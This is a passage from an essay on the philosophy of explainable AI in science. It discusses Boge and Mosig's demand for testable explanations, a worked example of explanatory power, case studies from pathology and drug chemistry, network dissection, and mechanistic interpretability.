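This differs from common practice, in which experts judge whether a heatmap looks right. Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, object that science does not normally treat expert opinion as the final test of an explanation. Costa da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, still compared four XAI methods partly by how well their heatmaps overlapped with areas that pathologists had marked. This helps identify bad heatmaps, but it favours whatever pathologists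 already recognise.

### How much a test can show

Despite the framework's name, Boge and Mosig do not think that a single failed prediction refutes a hypothesis. They prefer to speak of evidence that makes it more or less probable, and they borrow a measure of explanatory power from the philosophers Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, it is

[P(H|E) − P(H|¬E)] / [P(H|E) + P(H|¬E)]

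where P(H|E) is the probability of H if E occurs and P(H|¬E) is its probability if E does not occur. The result is 1 if H explains E perfectly, 0 if H is irrelevant to E, and −1 if H perfectly explains the absence of E.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is "the heatmap tracks tumour" and its rival H′ is "the heatmap tracks bright pixels". They are the only candidates, and each has a probability of 0.5. E is the finding that the heatmap agrees with a chemical stain that lets pathologists identify tumour. If H is true, E has a probability of 0.95. If H′ is true, E has a probability of only 0.10. The overall probability of E is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.525, so

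P(H|E) = 0.475 / 0.525 ≈ 0.90

P(H|¬E) = 0.025 / 0.475 ≈ 0.05

and the explanatory power of H is about 0.89. For H′ it is about −0.82, because bright pixels would lead one to expect disagreement with the stain. The first row of the table repeats this case, and the others change one assumption each.

| Situation | P(E\|H) | P(E\|H′) | P(H) before | P(H) after E | Explanatory power of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
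| Tumours are rarely bright | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Tumours are usually bright | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| H was very unlikely to begin with | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

If tumours are usually bright, agreement with the stain is nearly as likely under the rival hypothesis, so the test hardly helps to tell the two apart. The last row shows that a hypothesis can explain the evidence extremely well and still probably be false, so explanatory power can't replace the probability. The calculation also leaves out rival hypotheses nobody has thought of. For example, a heatmap that tracked densely packed cells might also agree with the stain.

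### Three case studies

Boge and Mosig apply these ideas to three studies. In the first, Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to classify tissue images as tumorous or not, and used activation maps to mark the areas that mattered most to the classification. The maps suggested that the network had learned to find cancerous cells. Since such maps can be misleading, the researchers compared them with a standard tissue stain, and the results were consistent with this hypothesis. According to Boge and Mosig, this is a real test, but the hypothesis explains the model's predictions and adds nothing new about how tumours arise. In 2024, they found that the explanations in the pathology studies they reviewed were testable in principle, but that researchers had mostly not tested them.

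The second study concerns microsatellite instability, a feature of some tumours that helps doctors predict whether immune therapy will work. Microsatellites are short, repeated stretches of DNA. When a cell can no longer repair copying errors, errors accumulate in its microsatellites. Some of the altered genes provoke the immune system, and immune cells move into the tumour. Wagner and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise such tumours from tissue images and obtained eight heatmaps for different patterns. One heatmap showed that the network relied on areas rich in mucus, which pathologists already associated with the condition.

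This explanation does refer to processes in the body. But Boge and Mosig point out that it relies almost entirely on prior knowledge, because biologists needed the known mechanism to make sense of the heatmaps. The heatmaps could have led to a new prediction only if they had highlighted something the mechanism did not include. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* (2026), a review, describes such checking against existing knowledge as a common use of XAI in cancer research, but also mentions cases in which XAI helps researchers decide which genes or pathways to investigate.

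Boge and Mosig regard the third study, on drugs that act on two proteins at once, as the real success. Such drugs can be useful in complex diseases. Feldmann and Bajorath (2021) had earlier found, in *Machine learning reveals that structural features distinguishing promiscuous and non-promiscuous compounds depend...*, that no general structural feature marks these compounds. The distinguishing features depend on the pair of proteins.

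Feldmann, Philipps and Bajorath (2021) then looked at individual pairs of targets in *Explainable machine learning predictions of dual-target compounds reveal characteristic structural features*. One pair was monoamine oxidase B, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, and the adenosine A2A receptor. The data contained 52 compounds active against both targets and 5,498 with recorded activity against only one. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.95 (the average of its success rates on the two groups).

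To find out which features the model used, the chemists calculated Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to a prediction when it is added to different combinations of the other features. The chemists took the five most important features of each correctly classified dual-target compound and kept the ten that occurred most often. These features often outlined caffeine when drawn onto the molecules. The caffeine structure occurred in 27 of the 52 dual-target compounds but in only 135 of the 5,498 others, and the model misclassified nearly all of those 135 as dual-target.

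Boge and Mosig read this as a causal hypothesis about chemistry, namely that containing caffeine makes certain compounds act on both proteins. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and found a study by Pretorius and colleagues in which caffeine derivatives acted on both proteins. Boge and Mosig conclude that the hypothesis passed an independent test.

### Is the caffeine test a strong one?

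The literature search confirms that some caffeine derivatives act on both proteins, but it is much weaker evidence that caffeine makes the difference. Feldmann and colleagues warn that many of the 135 supposedly single-target compounds may never have been tested on both proteins, and they found published reports of weak activity against the second protein for 17 of them. Chemists who want a dual-target drug will test their compounds on both proteins. If they favour caffeine derivatives, these will be common among the known dual-target compounds even if other structures would work equally well.

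That is a rival hypothesis, and it also predicts that a literature search will turn up caffeine derivatives with both effects. This resembles the second row of the table, where the evidence is likely either way.

The confirming study may also not have been independent of the training data. Boge and Mosig date the study to 2008, and the training data came from ChEMBL, a database that collects measurements largely from published papers. They state that the study's compounds were clearly distinct from those in the data, but Feldmann and colleagues do not report checking for overlap. Pharmacologists have also long known that caffeine blocks adenosine receptors, so prior knowledge contributed here too.

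In *Explaining Accurate Predictions of Multitarget Compounds with Machine Learning Models Derived for Individual Targets*, Lamens and Bajorath (2023) were later surprised to find that models built for individual proteins could also predict multitarget compounds accurately. Some features that seem characteristic of dual activity may therefore only help a compound act on one of the proteins.

Boge and Mosig themselves describe better tests. Chemists could alter the caffeine part of a molecule and test whether the molecule still acts on both proteins, or they could compare a varied group of compounds that contain caffeine with a varied group that do not. Software can suggest which changes to try. Lamens and Bajorath (2023), in *Explaining Multiclass Compound Activity Predictions Using Counterfactuals and Shapley Values*, identified small modifications to compounds that change the class a model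 predicts. Laboratory tests would still be needed to show whether the compounds' real activity also changes.

### Three paths to understanding

The caffeine study is one example of how a prediction can lead to an explanation. Boge describes three general ways this can happen. He argues that scientists ultimately use XAI to understand phenomena, even if their immediate aim is to explain a model, whereas people in medicine or law may have quite different aims.

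On the first path, scientists use XAI to find out how a model arrives at its predictions and adopt its method of discovery. They can learn a new approach to their subject when a model fails in an unexpected way or relies on a feature nobody had considered relevant. On the second, they use what they learn about the model to build a separate, explanatory model that makes the same predictions. Faucett and colleagues, for example, compared a network's decisions with those based on variables that physicists understand, to find a set of variables that could produce the same decisions. On the third, scientists study the predictions directly, without XAI, as biologists do with AlphaFold2. This usually leads to objectual understanding, although Boge says it may later help researchers explain related phenomena.

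The second path seems the most promising for explanatory understanding, because it gives scientists a model whose parts have a meaning. But Boge acknowledges that physicists have tried it on benchmark data they already understood well, where they knew which variables to look for, and that it may be much harder with data that nobody understands yet.

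## What follows for interpretability research

Boge's critique concerns science, where people want explanations to help them understand the world. Elsewhere they may want them for other reasons, so a method that disappoints a physicist can still be useful to a doctor or a judge. Boge therefore separates the proximate aim of XAI from its ultimate aim, a distinction he takes from the biologist Ernst Mayr. For example, the proximate cause of a warbler migrating on a particular day is the arrival of a cold wind, and the ultimate cause is that it would find too little food in winter. The proximate aim of XAI is to explain some aspect of a model to somebody, which is much the same everywhere, while the ultimate aim depends on the setting.

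In medicine, the ultimate aim is that patients accept the most reliable treatment, or that they survive. Boge cites a conference where attendees had to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death and a robot with a 2% risk but unknown workings. All but one chose the human. An explanation might have changed their minds even if nobody learned anything about tumours from it. In law, the ultimate aim is to establish who is accountable. If hiring software ranks a Black woman last because of her race, and a manager who has an explanation showing this still rejects her, the manager can bear responsibility.

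Neither aim requires new concepts, so Boge's worry about features that nobody can name hardly affects them. Explanations must still be faithful, because one that gives the wrong factor is useless for deciding who is to blame, and one that merely reassures patients could persuade them to accept a bad robot as easily as a good one.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the internal parts of a network and how they work together to produce its behaviour. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, defend this research mainly because they think it will help people predict and control AI systems, and so use them safely. An engineer who only wants to switch off a harmful behaviour may not need a theory of the feature behind it. But to predict what the network will do in a new situation, the engineer has to know when the feature occurs, which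 is hard if nobody can describe it.

TU Dortmund's *Project-Related Publications* lists work by Boge and his group up to late 2026, and none of the titles mention mechanistic interpretability. We therefore have to infer most of what his arguments imply for it. However, Kästner and Crook reply directly to one of his worries, and Boge has written about network dissection, an early method of the same kind.

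### Does a unit for beds amount to a concept of beds?

Bau and colleagues developed network dissection in 2017 to find out whether single units in image networks match concepts that people use. They took a large set of images with labels for every pixel, giving its colour and the object it belonged to. For each unit, they marked the areas where its activity was exceptionally high, using a cut-off that the unit exceeded only about half a percent of the time. They then compared these areas with the areas that carried a given label, across all the images:

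match = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one of the areas

Suppose a unit is highly active over 100 pixels, dogs cover 150 pixels, and 50 pixels are in both areas. The match is then 50/200, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues found the best agreement in the later layers, which tend to specialise in objects rather than colours or edges.

A match is only a correlation, so in 2018 Bau and colleagues tested whether such units have any effect. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one part produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They found units in the image-producing part that matched trees and set those units' activity to zero. The more units they switched off, the fewer trees appeared in the images.

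Boge compares this with Alzheimer's disease, in which patients who lose a concept tend to fail at naming, sorting and defining the same thing. He accepts that the tree units function in some ways like a concept. But he doubts that the network has the concept of a tree, even on a modest view in which a concept is a fairly stable mental representation that its owner can revise and connect with others. Some animals have concepts in this sense. The parrot Alex, for instance, could say whether two unfamiliar objects had the same colour or shape, and the best explanation seems to be that Alex could represent colour and shape separately and combine them in new ways.

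For the network's units, Boge proposes the term "functional concept proxy". Given a set of tasks T, something is a functional concept proxy if:

- it fulfils the same causal roles as a concept in every task in T, and
- it fails to do so in some task outside T.

This definition is broad enough to include simple devices. Boge grants that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", because engineers designed it that way. He thinks deep networks are special because they can develop proxies that nobody designed. They may also use these proxies to succeed at tasks where people fail, which is how the Actually Smart Hans problem arises.

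Boge uses a flaw in the image generator to argue that its units are only proxies. Some units produced vertical bars or smudges of greyish violet, and Bau and colleagues improved the images by switching those units off. A person would never learn that such smudges belong in a bedroom. Boge suggests that faint smudges, invisible to people, may regularly accompany the pixels that make up beds in photographs. If the network treats smudges as part of a bedroom just as it does beds, he argues, it has learned a correlation between patterns of pixels, and nothing in it means "bed".

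The argument is weaker than it looks, because Boge offers the link between smudges and beds as a possibility, and the study he cites was not designed to test for it. Switching off the smudge units also improved the images, which suggests that the network could produce the rest of the scene without them. The fault in those units is therefore poor evidence that other units have no meaning.

Boge has better evidence from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network fail. One network correctly classified a photograph of a panda, but after researchers added noise that people can't see, it classified the picture, with even greater confidence, as a gibbon. Simulated snow can also cause errors, and heavier snow is not generally more likely to cause them, even though it hides more of the object. What the network uses to recognise a panda evidently differs from what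 people use.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues instead that image networks form "conceptualizations" through a kind of abstraction from experience, and that this explains why they succeed in so many areas. He also thinks people often judge networks unfairly. A network has to choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot flag a picture as odd, and in some experiments people could predict which wrong label a network would give to an adversarial image. Boge replies that those experiments cover only a selection of adversarial images, and that others still make networks fail in ways people would not.

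This dispute is partly about how much a system must be able to do before it counts as having a concept or understanding something. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a system understands a property of something if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably connected to the thing itself and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn thinks deep networks often meet this standard but fall short of the scientific ideal, partly because their understanding does little to unify a subject. In 2024, Boge expected that networks trained on several kinds of input might soon have a better claim to real concepts.

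The most useful part of Boge's proposal is that a claim about a unit should come with a list of the tasks in which it holds, and interpretability researchers can adopt this without using the word "concept". For example, CLIP, a network that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on it. A heatmap could have highlighted the label, but as Kästner and Crook point out, it would not have explained why the label affected the classification more than the fruit did. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. On ordinary photographs, such a unit may function just as a concept of phones would, so anyone who tested it only on those would have missed that it also responds to the written word.

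Failures of this kind may have a general cause. Freeborn (2026) argues in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* that training usually finds patchwork solutions first, with separate components that each work locally. Once the predictions are good enough, little pressure remains to replace the patchwork with a single structure that applies everywhere.

### Taking a network apart

Kästner and Crook think most XAI divides the problem up too much, because each method answers a narrow question in a particular context and the answers often remain unconnected. They want researchers to study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by breaking its behaviour down into functions, finding the parts responsible, intervening on them, and combining the evidence.

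Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers wanted to know how it detects curves, and proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They generated, for each unit in the early layers, an image that activates it as strongly as possible, and sorted the units into families such as lines, curves and colour contrasts.
2. They traced the connections of the curve units back to the input. Units that respond to simple edge-like patterns feed into units for short lines, which feed into units for longer lines and slight curves, which in turn feed into the curve units.
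3. They considered a rival hypothesis, that the units respond only to certain curved objects. Tests with artificial shapes counted against it, because the units responded to curves whatever their colour and whether or not the shape was filled in.
4. One of them built a curve detector with the same structure by setting the weights by hand. It responded to the same images in much the same way as the original.

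The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, yet Olah and colleagues could describe its algorithm in a few English sentences. The version they built by hand is much stronger evidence that they understood the circuit than a heatmap that looks right, because it would probably have behaved differently if they had been wrong. The work therefore meets Boge and Mosig's demand that researchers test their explanations, although the hypothesis here is about the network, not the world.

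It also challenges Boge's claim that a trained network explains nothing by itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. The curve circuit fits their view quite well, since its 50,000 parameters are organised in a way that people can follow. Boge could answer that the circuit acquired its meaning when the researchers interpreted it.

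Kästner and Crook also respond to Boge's worry that people may lack the concepts to describe what a network uses. They argue that forming new concepts is an ordinary part of science, something the life sciences have done many times. For example, Olah and colleagues borrowed the idea of recurring "motifs" from systems biology. In the network Olah's group studied, Schubert and colleagues identified "high-low frequency detectors", units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other.

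This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks the problem is insoluble, but Boge does not claim that. The examples are also fairly easy. Curves were already familiar, and the high-low frequency detector combines two ideas that anyone who works with images knows. These examples do not show how researchers would handle a feature as strange as quantum spin was to the physicists who first had to make sense of it.

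It is also unclear how far the method extends. Kästner and Crook acknowledge that it takes much more time and money than ordinary XAI, though they expect automation to help and findings about one network to carry over to others. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic interpretability is still largely a qualitative science that depends on human judgement and has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

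### Which kind of opacity does this reduce?

The curve study reduces what-opacity, because people now know that the network uses curves. It does little to reduce how-opacity in Boge's sense, since it examines a finished network and not how training produced the circuit. Other work does address training. Kästner and Crook mention a study by Nanda and colleagues of how mechanisms develop as a network learns, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* identifies this development as something mathematical theorists and interpretability researchers could study together.

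But the main result of the curve study fits neither of Boge's categories well. It shows how the finished network gets from pixels to curves. Someone could know that the network uses curves, and even how training led to this, without knowing the steps of that computation. Søgaard's inference-opacity, which concerns why a network gives a certain output for a certain input, fits the result better.

The same gap may explain why Kästner and Crook describe what-opacity in two ways. In their 2024 paper, it concerns the information in the data that a network has learned to exploit, and they call this opacity only part of the problem that mechanistic interpretability aims to solve. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, they use the term for not knowing how a network's internal structure turns inputs into outputs. The first description is closer to Boge's.

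### Prediction and understanding

*Don't Fear the Bogeyman* is mainly a reply to the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who argues that neuroscientists' models provide less understanding as they get better at predicting the brain. Crook and Kästner agree that accurate models are often harder to understand, but they deny that this makes the brain harder to understand, because understanding a model is different from using it to understand a phenomenon.

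They illustrate this with two imaginary scientists who study a system that depends on five factors. Bob's model adds two quantities, and he understands it perfectly, but its predictions are poor. Alice's model includes all five factors. She makes mistakes in the arithmetic and always leaves one factor out, yet her predictions are reasonably accurate. Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, Alice understands the system better.

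The example is partly circular. Crook and Kästner count the abilities to predict a phenomenon, answer questions about it and intervene on it as marks of understanding. Boge would object that a scientist can predict accurately without having an explanation. If Alice also knows what each factor stands for, her model already differs from a typical deep network.

Their distinction is sound, however, and Boge can accept it. He does not claim that better predictions must reduce understanding. One of his own three paths to understanding is to use a network to build a separate model that does explain the phenomenon.

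One of their real cases comes from research on working memory. Kozachkov and colleagues trained networks to remember items during a delay, some with a mechanism that briefly changes connection strengths and some without. Both kinds coped with distractions, but those with the mechanism tolerated the loss of connections better, and their activity was more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. This somewhat supports the hypothesis that the brain uses a similar mechanism. But neuroscientists had proposed the mechanism years earlier, and the researchers built it into the networks, so they already had the concept they needed.

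### Putting features into words

Boge thought it unlikely that a network could describe what it had found, though this would help a great deal. He argued that a system with real concepts could probably teach them to people, but a network with mere proxies would tend to give reasons that sound like nonsense, even when its predictions use something valuable in the data. He was writing about models such as Google's PaLM, which could produce a chain of reasoning for an answer, and he mentioned the suspicion that people had picked out the best examples.

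His conclusion does not follow from his definition. A proxy can stand in for a concept in any set of tasks as long as it fails at some other task, and it could succeed at describing a feature in words. Whether networks can do this therefore needs to be tested. Many scientific networks cannot do it by themselves, because they produce no language. AlphaFold2, for example, outputs the shape of a protein.

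Language models can at least try to report on their internal activity. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept in a language model, added that pattern to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. A model's statements can therefore depend on its internal activity, though Claude Opus 4.1's did so unreliably.

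The experiment used concepts that already have names, because Lindsey needed to know the right answer. A feature without a name is a harder case. A model could describe it only by combining existing words. People would then have to check the description as they would a hypothesis based on a heatmap, for instance by using it to predict when the feature will occur.

### Concepts that were new to people

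A network can also pass on a concept without describing it. Schut and colleagues looked for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns corresponding to strategic ideas. They kept only those that helped a weaker version of the program choose better moves and that AlphaZero's games captured better than human games did.

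Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better the second time. With so few players, practice may explain some of the improvement, but the study is good evidence that experts can learn something outside their own tradition from a network. This counts against the idea that people cannot come to understand an unfamiliar feature.

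However, chess has fixed rules, and players can test a concept by whether it leads to better moves. A grandmaster can learn to use a concept without being able to state it or explain why it works. Scientists also need to know whether a concept applies to something outside the network, and they have to do experiments to find out.

Crook and Kästner propose a procedure for this in neuroscience. Researchers would train a network on a task that animals perform, compare its behaviour with what they know about the animals, and use interpretability methods to find out how the network works. They would then turn the findings into hypotheses about the brain and test them with ordinary laboratory methods.

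The nearest example they know of is a study by Willeke and colleagues of V4, a visual area in the brains of macaques. The researchers designed images to excite individual neurons as strongly as possible. They found groups of neurons that respond most strongly to eye-like shapes, fur, grids or curves, and noticed a striking similarity to single units in InceptionV1. They suggested that networks like it could be used to predict how groups of neurons in V4 respond to boundaries between colours.

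Crook and Kästner write that the work of Willeke and colleagues precisely matches the last three steps of their procedure, which is too generous. Willeke and colleagues used a network to help form a hypothesis, but they described the experiments on live animals that would verify it as a possible next step.
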